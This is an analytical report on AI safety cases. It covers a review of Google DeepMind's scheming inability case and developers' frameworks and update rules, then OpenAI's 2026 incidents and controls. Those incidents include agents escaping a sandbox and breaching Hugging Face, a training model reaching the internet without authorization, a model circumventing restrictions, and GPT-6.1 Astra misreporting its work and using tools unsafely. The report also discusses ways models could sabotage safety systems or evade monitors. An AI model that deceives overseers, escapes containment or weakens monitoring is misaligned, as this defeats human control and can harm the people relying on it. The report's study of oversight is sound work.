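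A failed test can also have several explanations. The agent might use its tools badly, or it might understand its situation and not act on it. Barrett and colleagues therefore ask how much more likely the results would be if the safety claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without an ability fails a test 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 20% of the time, a failure raises confidence that the model lacks the ability from 50% to 83%. If a model with the ability would fail 60% of the time, confidence rises only to 61%.

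The reviewers published no numbers of their own because the inputs are subjective and the tests overlap. They judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on these tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the two abilities in actual use.

### How long the case was meant to last

According to Barrett and colleagues, Phuong and colleagues limited the case to "immediate successors" within four months. That period ended in September 2025 if counted from publication. The reviewers call the limit informal because it has no measurable criteria, and a model's immediate successor could be slightly more capable or much more capable.

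Google DeepMind cites the safety case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which summarises the model's tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. It also uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may reach such a level before the next assessment. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google DeepMind makes a broader assumption in the card that if a model stays under the alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level either.

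This holds only if the gap between the two is large enough. If $C$ is the score at the critical level, $g$ the fastest plausible gain per month and $T$ the number of months between tests, the alert threshold $A$ must satisfy

$$A \leq C - gT$$

Cyber results show how large the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level may need to be. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 models solved six of 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. If the alert threshold had been seven and the critical level nine, the Gemini 2.5 models would have raised no alert and Gemini 3 Pro would have been past the critical level. In fact, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyber. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 harder challenges and concluded that it was below the critical level because it solved none of them from start to finish.

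It was unclear what would follow if a model breached the thresholds for stealth and situational awareness. In September 2025, Google DeepMind called its misalignment levels exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Yet two months later, it relied on the inability claim for Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but Google DeepMind considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness.

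According to the same report, outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, although it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage and was unlikely to cause a catastrophe that way. Research sabotage is one of the three threats in the safety case. If Gemini models became better at it while scores on Phuong and colleagues' tests stayed roughly level, those tests may not track the threat closely.

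#### Updates after deployment

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, added a "Tracked Capability Level" for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches it, the company will periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including from high-risk internal use. It can accept that risk if mitigations have reduced it enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Google DeepMind would then be relying on control or trustworthiness instead of inability.

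The tracked level is lower than the threshold in the safety case. A model reaches the tracked level when it has enough awareness and stealth to get around "basic" oversight, while Phuong and colleagues set their threshold at the abilities of the most skilled humans. A model could therefore need periodic risk assessments and still pass the 2025 safety case.

Google DeepMind's rules for updating safety cases do not clearly apply to its scheming inability case. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2 of the framework in February 2025, it said it would continue to review and update safety cases after deployment. In version 3.1, the company says that safety cases "may be updated" in response to monitoring or incidents, and that an internal governance body will review material updates. But the company requires safety cases only for models that have reached a critical level. An inability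 case argues that a model has not reached a dangerous level, so these rules do not require anyone to revisit it.

Google DeepMind repeats its capability assessment before releasing a new version externally if that version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. It looks for such gains after post-training runs, so it could miss gains from new scaffolding. This rule also applies to external releases, whereas the safety case is about use inside the company.

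### Six reviewers and four person-months

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months altogether. The team included people from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and the research organisation SaferAI. Some reviewers had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with Google DeepMind. Mary Phuong clarified the intended top claim before they started, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. METR, which tests frontier models, had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports. Google DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the review.

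The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that team member Robin Bloomfield had developed with John Rushby. It builds on the claims, arguments, evidence notation and aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The developer has to justify each step of the argument and explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim. It also has to answer every defeater, or assess the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. Reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe. They can also write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

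Barrett and colleagues found gaps in most parts of the case:

- **System.** Phuong and colleagues do not say whether the "AI model" includes scaffolding, tools and memory. The reviewers drew up a model of the deployed system with eleven components, among them the people who supervise it, and concluded that the tests cover only the language model.
- **Setting.** "Internal deployment" could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail.
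- **Harm.** The paper does not define "severe". The reviewers used their own definition: a single incident with losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.
- **Open defeaters.** Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system may act faster than people, have skills that its overseers cannot follow, or receive weaker oversight because checking is expensive. They still expect the case to hold in the near future, but do not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it is acceptable.

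The first criticism is slightly too strong, at least for the later tests, because Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro scaffolding that helped it reason and plan. But that scaffolding did not reproduce the permissions, stored memory and human checks of a real deployment.

The reviewers also judged the safety case by the standards for one that supports a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it that way. It is unreasonable to expect a research paper to contain a full hazard log and a numerical risk target. But the company later used this paper's conclusion to discount a finding of deception, so it is fair to expect the paper to define the system and discuss the known defeaters.

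### What two accidents show about sabotage

The high bar for stealth depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues offer two counter-examples, neither of which required anyone to hide anything. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, because Knight Capital lost less than $1 billion.

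An accident can refute a claim about deliberate action only if the claim is broad enough to include accidental harm. The top claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. Barrett and colleagues understand that Google DeepMind worded it this way on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is strong evidence against that assumption, because ordinary controls let through a change that did severe harm.

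The outage is much weaker evidence about the narrower claim that a schemer would need great stealth. It shows that controls can fail, but not how often they do. Companies make huge numbers of changes, and people remember the one that went wrong. A saboteur has to get a particular harmful change through and may have only one chance.

An invented example shows what the narrower claim depends on. Suppose that staff miss 1% of harmful changes. If they withdraw a model the first time they catch it, its chance of success is 1%. If they treat every harmful change they catch as an honest mistake and let the model continue, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

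$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

How much stealth a model needs therefore depends on whether staff investigate its errors. Phuong and colleagues' comparison with employees is most convincing where a company examines a model's suspicious mistakes as seriously as those of a person with the same access.

Barrett and colleagues mention a third case, Société Générale, only briefly, but it is more relevant because it involved deliberate action under ordinary oversight. In 2008 the bank discovered that a trader had concealed unauthorised positions, which cost it billions of euros. Google DeepMind could reply that the trader was unusually good at hiding them, but nobody can settle the point without a definition of "top human-level" stealth.

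### Triggers and boundaries for this case

This safety case relies on a model lacking certain abilities, some of which a frontier developer is trying to build. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness makes an agent more useful. Stealth draws on planning and creativity, and deception requires understanding what other people think, which helps even in ordinary conversation. The developer's normal work therefore tends to make the case false. Barrett and colleagues want the developer to explain why it expects the case to last anyway, and what behaviour would show that it no longer holds.

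For this they ask for validity boundaries and re-evaluation triggers. The boundaries should cover the model version, deployment setting and capability thresholds. The triggers are events that oblige the developer to reassess the case, such as model updates, capability jumps, changes in deployment scope and new information about threats. They also want developers to record near misses and unusual behaviour during operation and use them to update the risk assessment.

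The review contains no such list for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One could look like this (the conditions and numbers are invented):

| What the case relies on | Validity boundary | Re-evaluation trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model | Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions trained from it, for four months after the tests | Further training, or three months since the tests |
| Low situational awareness | At most four of the eleven tests solved | Success on a test that earlier versions failed |
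| Low stealth | Worse than skilled people on the two most informative tests | A clear rise on either test |
| The tested scaffolding | No memory between sessions and no tools beyond those in the tests | A request for a new tool, more memory or wider permissions |
| Limited use | Named teams at Google DeepMind, with no power to change live Google services | A request from a new team or for a new type of task |
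| Careful supervision | Staff review every change to safety software and catch at least 90% of planted faults | A catch rate below 95%, or more changes per reviewer |
| Adequate testing | No credible outside result beyond these limits | A higher score from outside testers, a near miss or a newly described threat |

Most triggers come before their boundary so that the developer has time to act. Barrett and colleagues do not specify what should happen once a system crosses a boundary. A cautious rule would withdraw any permission that depends on the safety case until someone outside the product team approves a new case.

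Test scores cannot be the only triggers. Barrett and colleagues argue that stealth tests will eventually stop working, because a sufficiently stealthy model would defeat them. The time limit, the list of permissions and the planted faults would still work against such a model, since none of them depends on the model showing what it can do.

Gemini 3 Pro would have set off several of these triggers because it was a new model, it had made gains on awareness tests, and outsiders had found it better at research sabotage. Google DeepMind repeated the tests and checked that the model's written reasoning was still readable, which helps staff monitor the model. But for the premise that severe harm requires stealth at the level of top humans, it only cited the 2025 paper. The table would also have required Google DeepMind to show that staff still supervised the model as closely as the argument assumes.

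A time limit does not cover all the lasting effects of a model's work. Barrett and colleagues describe a model that helps build the safety systems for its successors and weakens those systems, either on purpose or because staff rely on it too much. The harm might come months or years later, when the company deploys a more capable model. The developer would therefore need to record which safety software each model worked on and recheck that software before trusting it with a successor.

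Outside review is hard to fit into a four-month period. Barrett and colleagues took three months for one round. Even if they had begun on the day of publication, they would have finished with only a month left in the case's period. Their review appeared almost a year after the safety case and about five months after the report on Gemini 3 Pro. They leave open whether a faster review is possible. A developer could save time by having outsiders examine slow-changing premises, such as the need for stealth and the quality of supervision, once a year and check only the new test results and permissions for each version.

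## Update duties and stopping rules in developers' own frameworks

Google DeepMind gave its scheming case a four-month limit, but no rule obliged the company to reopen the case after that. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which a company can sign to show that it complies with the EU AI Act, now requires developers to write and revisit a different kind of document, the Safety and Security Model Report. The report describes how the developer assessed a model's risks and what it did to reduce them. OpenAI does not call its reports safety cases, but it has promised to update them when its reasons for accepting a model's risks weaken.

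### When a developer has to update its model report

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with the code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI (2026) said when it published the framework in May that its older Preparedness Framework would remain the basis for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI will update a model report if it has good reason to think that "the basis for considering the model's systemic risks acceptable has been materially undermined". It gives three examples:

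- The model's capabilities "materially change through further post-training", which is the training that follows pre-training.
- The model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases risk.
- A serious incident occurs.

The examples in OpenAI's framework cover retraining, changes in use and new tools that OpenAI itself adds. They do not mention scaffolding that customers build or better ways of eliciting a model's existing capabilities, although the general wording could include both. OpenAI has reason to expect that these will reveal further capabilities, because the framework treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

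Even if none of this happens, OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if any one of these conditions holds:

- The model's capabilities "have not materially changed since the last update".
- OpenAI plans to release "a more capable model in less than a month".
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the code.

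The first exception does not account for changes in use, such as security professionals subscribing to the hypothetical chatbot in the first section. OpenAI's general trigger could still apply, but only if someone had noticed who the new users were.

The exception for upcoming releases favours companies that release often. If a company releases a more capable model every three months and its checks fall at random times, about one check in three will fall in the month before a release. Customers may keep using the old model after the new one is released, or the new one may never appear, as when OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The third exception is a marginal claim, so, like CSIRO's pattern, it raises the question of which model to compare with.

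The framework also sets no deadline for the new risk assessment that OpenAI completes between a trigger and an update, and the update rule does not restrict the model in the meantime. OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated version or suspects that the risk has changed, which could shorten the delay.

Another clause comes closer to a dynamic safety case by requiring OpenAI to write down a validity boundary. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents its justification, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For the invented chatbot, a useful condition would be that it solves more than two of the 40 exercises for either step. "A major improvement in capability" would also fit the wording, but nobody could tell when the chatbot had met that condition.

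The precision of these conditions also matters legally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could easily check whether OpenAI made its six-month decision, but it would be much harder to show that OpenAI had grounds to believe something and ignored them.

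Anthropic says the Risk Reports it publishes will describe how it checks a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. The aim is to find any "egregious inconsistencies" that Claude itself can detect. This is evidence for a trustworthiness argument, because rewards shape what a model is disposed to do. However, a model that had already learned a bad habit might not recognise the data that caused it, so someone other than Claude should check part of the sample. METR could do this when it reviews the reports, since its contact with Anthropic should help it judge whether the sample is representative.

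### What twelve frameworks promised in late 2025

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, all then at SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored three of the four areas the criteria covered, another scored the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%.

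They distinguish key risk indicators, which are proxies for the level of risk and usually measure what a model can do, from key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. A framework should pair them, so that when a model reaches a threshold on a risk indicator, its safeguards must meet a threshold on the matching control indicator. These pairs would work much like safety performance indicators.

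| What a dynamic safety case would need | Scores in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| A fixed schedule for capability tests | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90%; seven of the twelve 10% or less |
| Numerical thresholds for capability | Eight of the twelve 10% or less |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | Nobody above 10% |
| Tracking of risk factors outside the model | Ten of the twelve 10% or less |
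| Monitoring for new kinds of risk after release | Nine of the twelve 10% or less |
| A commitment to stop if safeguards fall short | Four companies 50%; the other eight 25% or less |

Companies did better at promising to measure capability than at saying what they would do with the results. Overall scores for monitoring risk indicators ranged from 0% for Cohere to 64% for Anthropic. Anthropic was the only company to schedule tests both by time and by the amount of computation used in training. Naver promised a test every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. No company set a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, so even a company that monitored them closely would have had no agreed point at which to act.

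Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do. A company that ignores a detailed document scores better than one with good habits and a short document. The researchers also marked down discretionary phrases such as "may consider". This seems fair for a document that outsiders use to hold a company to account, but it penalises companies that admit uncertainty. SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

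Anthropic replaced the policy behind its scores in February 2026, and Google DeepMind revised its framework in April. OpenAI's six-month check is a firm commitment, the kind Stelling and colleagues reward, but its lighter evaluations are discretionary. OpenAI's May framework also lowers the threshold for severe harm from thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI still does not state what probability of such harm it would accept, or set a numerical standard that its safeguards must meet.

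### Failures that the evaluations had missed

The duty to update model reports applies mainly to released models, because OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only in some cases. Most of what OpenAI stopped in 2026 was training, testing or use by its own staff, and it developed the rules for stopping these activities separately over the summer and autumn.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that can work unattended for very long periods. While a limited group of staff used it under monitoring, it sometimes got around restrictions in ways the pre-deployment evaluations had not revealed. OpenAI paused access to the model because people saw behaviour they judged unacceptable, although no score had crossed a threshold.

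OpenAI then turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that looks at a whole session instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This is a weakness if the alert is about something other than the user's own files, because the user is the person who most wants the work finished.

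Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. If it had replayed 20 sessions, a number chosen only for illustration, and missed nothing serious, the true rate of serious misses in such sessions could still be as high as 14%, by the method used earlier for cyber tasks. The safeguards had also been designed with these failures in mind, so the replay is weak evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of failure. OpenAI similarly concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. It reported no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access.

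This was a recognisable but incomplete revision of a safety case. After an incident disproved an assumption about the evaluations, the company withdrew the permission that depended on it and gathered new evidence before restoring it. But the company had not said in advance which observations would count against the assumption, so another team could have seen the same behaviour and carried on.

### Astra and the 30-minute rule

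OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. Models at the High level need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. After preliminary tests of Astra, an unreleased model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as the framework required.

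This case links a claim (Astra is below Critical) to an indicator (its results on cyber evaluations), a threshold and a consequence. OpenAI also rightly placed the burden of proof on the claim that Astra was below Critical. It acted when its tests no longer supported that claim, even though they had not shown that Astra was at the Critical level. However, the threshold is described in words, not as a number, and OpenAI's governance framework calls such decisions a "holistic judgment", so two careful assessors could disagree about when a set of results stops ruling out a level.

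Other pauses that summer had a less specific basis. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cyber evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing research jobs in which a model could run code or use tools with internet access, and then decided job by job which could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until there was "more evidence of alignment". The post, dated 18 August, does not specify how much evidence would be enough.

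OpenAI later explained that a model with advanced cyber skills could cause harm without a malicious user, including during development. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, says in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

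The August post also sets time limits for responding to suspicious activity. Detectors inside the model pass such activity to automated investigators, which check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used by the monitored activity.

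These times bear on whether a developer can notice, decide and stop before the harm becomes unacceptable, the question raised by the cyber template's claim about novel attacks. In November, OpenAI said it could cut off a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If staff use the full time allowed, the three steps take about 61 minutes. The July incident gives one indication of how much time a developer might have. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox (the isolated test environment) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If staff had taken 30 minutes to decide, OpenAI would have stopped the agents over 29 hours before the breach.

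This is better evidence than a policy that promises a prompt response, but it comes from a replay of an incident that OpenAI already understood. A more capable model might need much less than 30 hours. The 61 minutes also start only when the monitoring system detects something, so they do not limit how long undetected activity can continue.

An alert of this kind is general monitoring, not a safety performance indicator, because it is not tied to a particular claim. Staff can stop a run without learning which assumption failed, but to revise a safety case, someone would have to work out whether the model had become more capable, the isolation was weaker than expected, or the training had encouraged the behaviour.

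### Safety cases for training runs

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited, unauthorized access to the internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later (Business Today's report on the monitoring system). OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days (IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, in Chinese). Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet (The Insider, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, in Russian).

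The 30-minute rule applies to a single activity, so OpenAI stopped far more than the rule required. That was reasonable, because a fault in shared isolation weakens the case for every run that relies on that isolation, including runs where the model has behaved well.

During this pause, on 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In them, OpenAI asks for a documented safety argument before a reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and says that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

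Some of the proposals would connect a claim to an indicator. OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set "blocking thresholds", which presumably stop a run or keep a model from advancing. This would make propensity indicators somewhat easier to interpret. If a developer blocked models that recognise more than half of their tests, it could allow for the worst case by doubling the measured bound on misbehaviour. The developer would need to measure recognition reliably, though, and the measurement would be too low if a model noticed a test without mentioning it.

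According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a training run. The managers in charge of training would be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident response. This would give them a reason not to report incidents if the company penalized them for any incident, rather than judging how well their team handled it.

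The guidelines also call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This goes further than the August rule, under which a person had to start the pause. But someone on call could prevent the automatic pause by acknowledging each alert immediately without resolving it, so OpenAI would still need the August rule for alerts that somebody has read but not explained.

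OpenAI wants to be able to trace where else it has used a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or grade other models. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case had worried that a model might weaken the safety systems of its successors. A developer with such records could reopen the safety cases of later models as well as the misaligned model's own.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers the guidelines far better than existing practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would count an attempt as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. This is a good suggestion for a safety case with several layers, because a blocked attempt may support the claim that containment works but counts against any claim that the model would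 not try. A developer that recorded only successful breaches would learn about the model's propensity only after the other protections had failed.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

At about the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models whose training had been halted. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, not always telling users honestly what it had or had not done. She said it was also worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

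These are propensity indicators, and they stopped a release. The reasoning resembles the marginal claim in CSIRO's continuous-evolution pattern, that a new version is no less safe than the last. GPT-6.1 Astra failed that comparison. However, Jain explained the decision only in relative terms and gave no score that the model would have had to reach. GPT-6 Astra is also a weak standard, since it had carried out unsanctioned attacks in the AI Security Institute's simulations, and a successor that did equally badly would have passed.

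It is hard to tell how much safety concerns alone drove the decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it part of the "normal course" and said that the model would not have been good for users. A model that misreports its work is a poor product as well as a risk, so the decision does not show that OpenAI would withhold a model that customers wanted. OpenAI has rejected one trained version but hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and future GPT-6 models. If later versions also misreport their work, it will need to find out whether the base model is responsible.

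### A review at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a more general system. A model needs a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move to external deployment. At each stage, the company asks whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to.

The safety argument changes from one stage to the next, so a favourable review at the research stage cannot justify internal use. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and continually has its strongest models try to break this isolation. Once employees use a model for practical work, it may have access to the internet, Slack and the company's code, so evidence about the isolation does little to show that the model is safe. OpenAI then relies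 more on alignment and on controls around the model.

Monitoring matters at every stage, and OpenAI evaluates each model's monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. If OpenAI set a minimum level, monitorability could become a proper indicator for the claim that staff would notice misbehaviour. The post is less definite about who confirms the results, saying only that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" review or oversee them.

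Earlier in November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut research jobs off from its models. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that any job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Each job receives an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a monitor or a researcher orders a stop, the job stops receiving output from the model within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests.

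This makes a safety case a condition for running a job, which none of the earlier proposals had achieved at a frontier developer. But in the published descriptions, a stop applies to the job, not to its safety case. Suppose 400 jobs depend on one case, and a failure in one job disproves the case's claim about isolation. Stopping only that job leaves the other 399 running under a safety case that no longer holds. Each job is already linked to its case, so OpenAI could make Control Room stop all 400 when someone withdraws the case. After the September incident, the company achieved a similar effect by halting its most capable models altogether.

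Outsiders cannot yet judge how well the system works. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often the system has stopped jobs or acted on false alarms. Those figures would help show whether staff use the system when it is inconvenient.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Unlike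 the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case, these assessors can see source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. This access does not in itself allow them to veto a run.

OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers follow a similar rule. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggest requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

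They would define the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually occur in a text of $N$ words the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gave each word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. A developer can track perplexity throughout training and could use it to spot an approaching limit before anyone runs a cyber test. But perplexity does not fall when a finished model gets better tools, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that it does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI would combine it with other evaluations.

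Pachocki also accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. Shared limits could reduce that disadvantage if every developer had to stop at the same point, but the proposal does not settle who would enforce them.

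## Whether the systems-engineering method fits general-purpose models

OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI training can match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. Some critics think this is because AI researchers took the name and notation from safety engineering but left out most of the work behind them, which implies that developers should follow other industries more closely. Others think the method depends on assumptions that don't hold for language models, in which case closer imitation would make safety cases more convincing without making anyone safer.

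### What AI researchers left out

Feakins and colleagues start from the argument in both 2024 papers that developers should use safety cases because safety-critical industries already use them. That argument only works if developers copy what those industries actually do. If no technique carries over, the record of nuclear power or aviation doesn't support using safety cases for AI, and developers should find another name for presenting evidence at release.

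The biggest gap in frontier AI safety cases is that they mostly justify a finished model. In safety engineering, work on the safety case starts when development starts and continues until the operator takes the system out of service. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Manufacturers do test what a bird strike does to an engine, but this is one step in a much longer argument. A developer that only tests its finished model is relying on those tests having found nothing wrong.

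This criticism is stronger for development than for the period after release. Feakins and colleagues do not discuss the Dynamic Safety Case Management System, which covers that later period. Their condition is also not literally met, since most of the frontier AI papers use engineering notation and some list defeaters.

The track record of safety cases is also too weak to support the argument. Like Buhl and colleagues, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work. This concession comes from a supporter of the method, since Ibrahim Habli also co-wrote the paper with Feakins. UK regulators usually introduced safety cases after a disaster, such as the Windscale nuclear fire of 1957, the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion of 1988 and the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. A disaster also changes budgets,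 inspections and attitudes, so it is hard to credit any later improvement to safety cases alone. Even if AI developers copied the method faithfully, the evidence for it would be modest, so they need a separate reason for each technique they adopt.

#### A safety argument that starts before training

Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events sit below this goal: the model enables someone to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it is deceptively aligned, meaning it only appears to share its developer's goals. For each event, the developer argues separately about its controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

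In a related example, a developer might reduce the weapons risk in steps. The model knows about such weapons from its pre-training data, which contains too much relevant material to remove completely. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. This is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A named risk owner then accepts the remaining risk or pays for further measures. The owner may also have to accept side effects, since human feedback can make a model more sycophantic.

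Starting a safety case early allows it to cover decisions that a release test cannot undo. For example, managers could ask before development whether to build a model that performs better but reasons in a form people cannot read. That choice limits how well anyone can monitor the model later, and it is already fixed if the safety case is written at release.

The sketch shows how an argument could be structured but does not make a successful one, because its evidence comes from published research and not from tests of a single system. Feakins and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to reduce the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. The developer would first need to know how the rate in tests relates to the rate in actual use, and how much harm a typical incident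 causes.

### Assumptions that language models break

Lee and colleagues explain why closer imitation may not be enough. Traditional safety cases assume that engineers build to a precise specification, that they can identify hazards systematically, that the same inputs give the same outputs, and that the design stays fixed until the next certification. Developers of language models instead train on vast amounts of data with a simple objective, such as predicting the next word. This causes four main problems:

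- Developers discover many capabilities after training, so they have no requirement to trace them back to.
- There is often no stable ground truth, as with the government tenders.
- Suppliers can change a model without notice.
- Behaviour depends heavily on context, including prompts, retrieved documents, tools and the way people work with the system.

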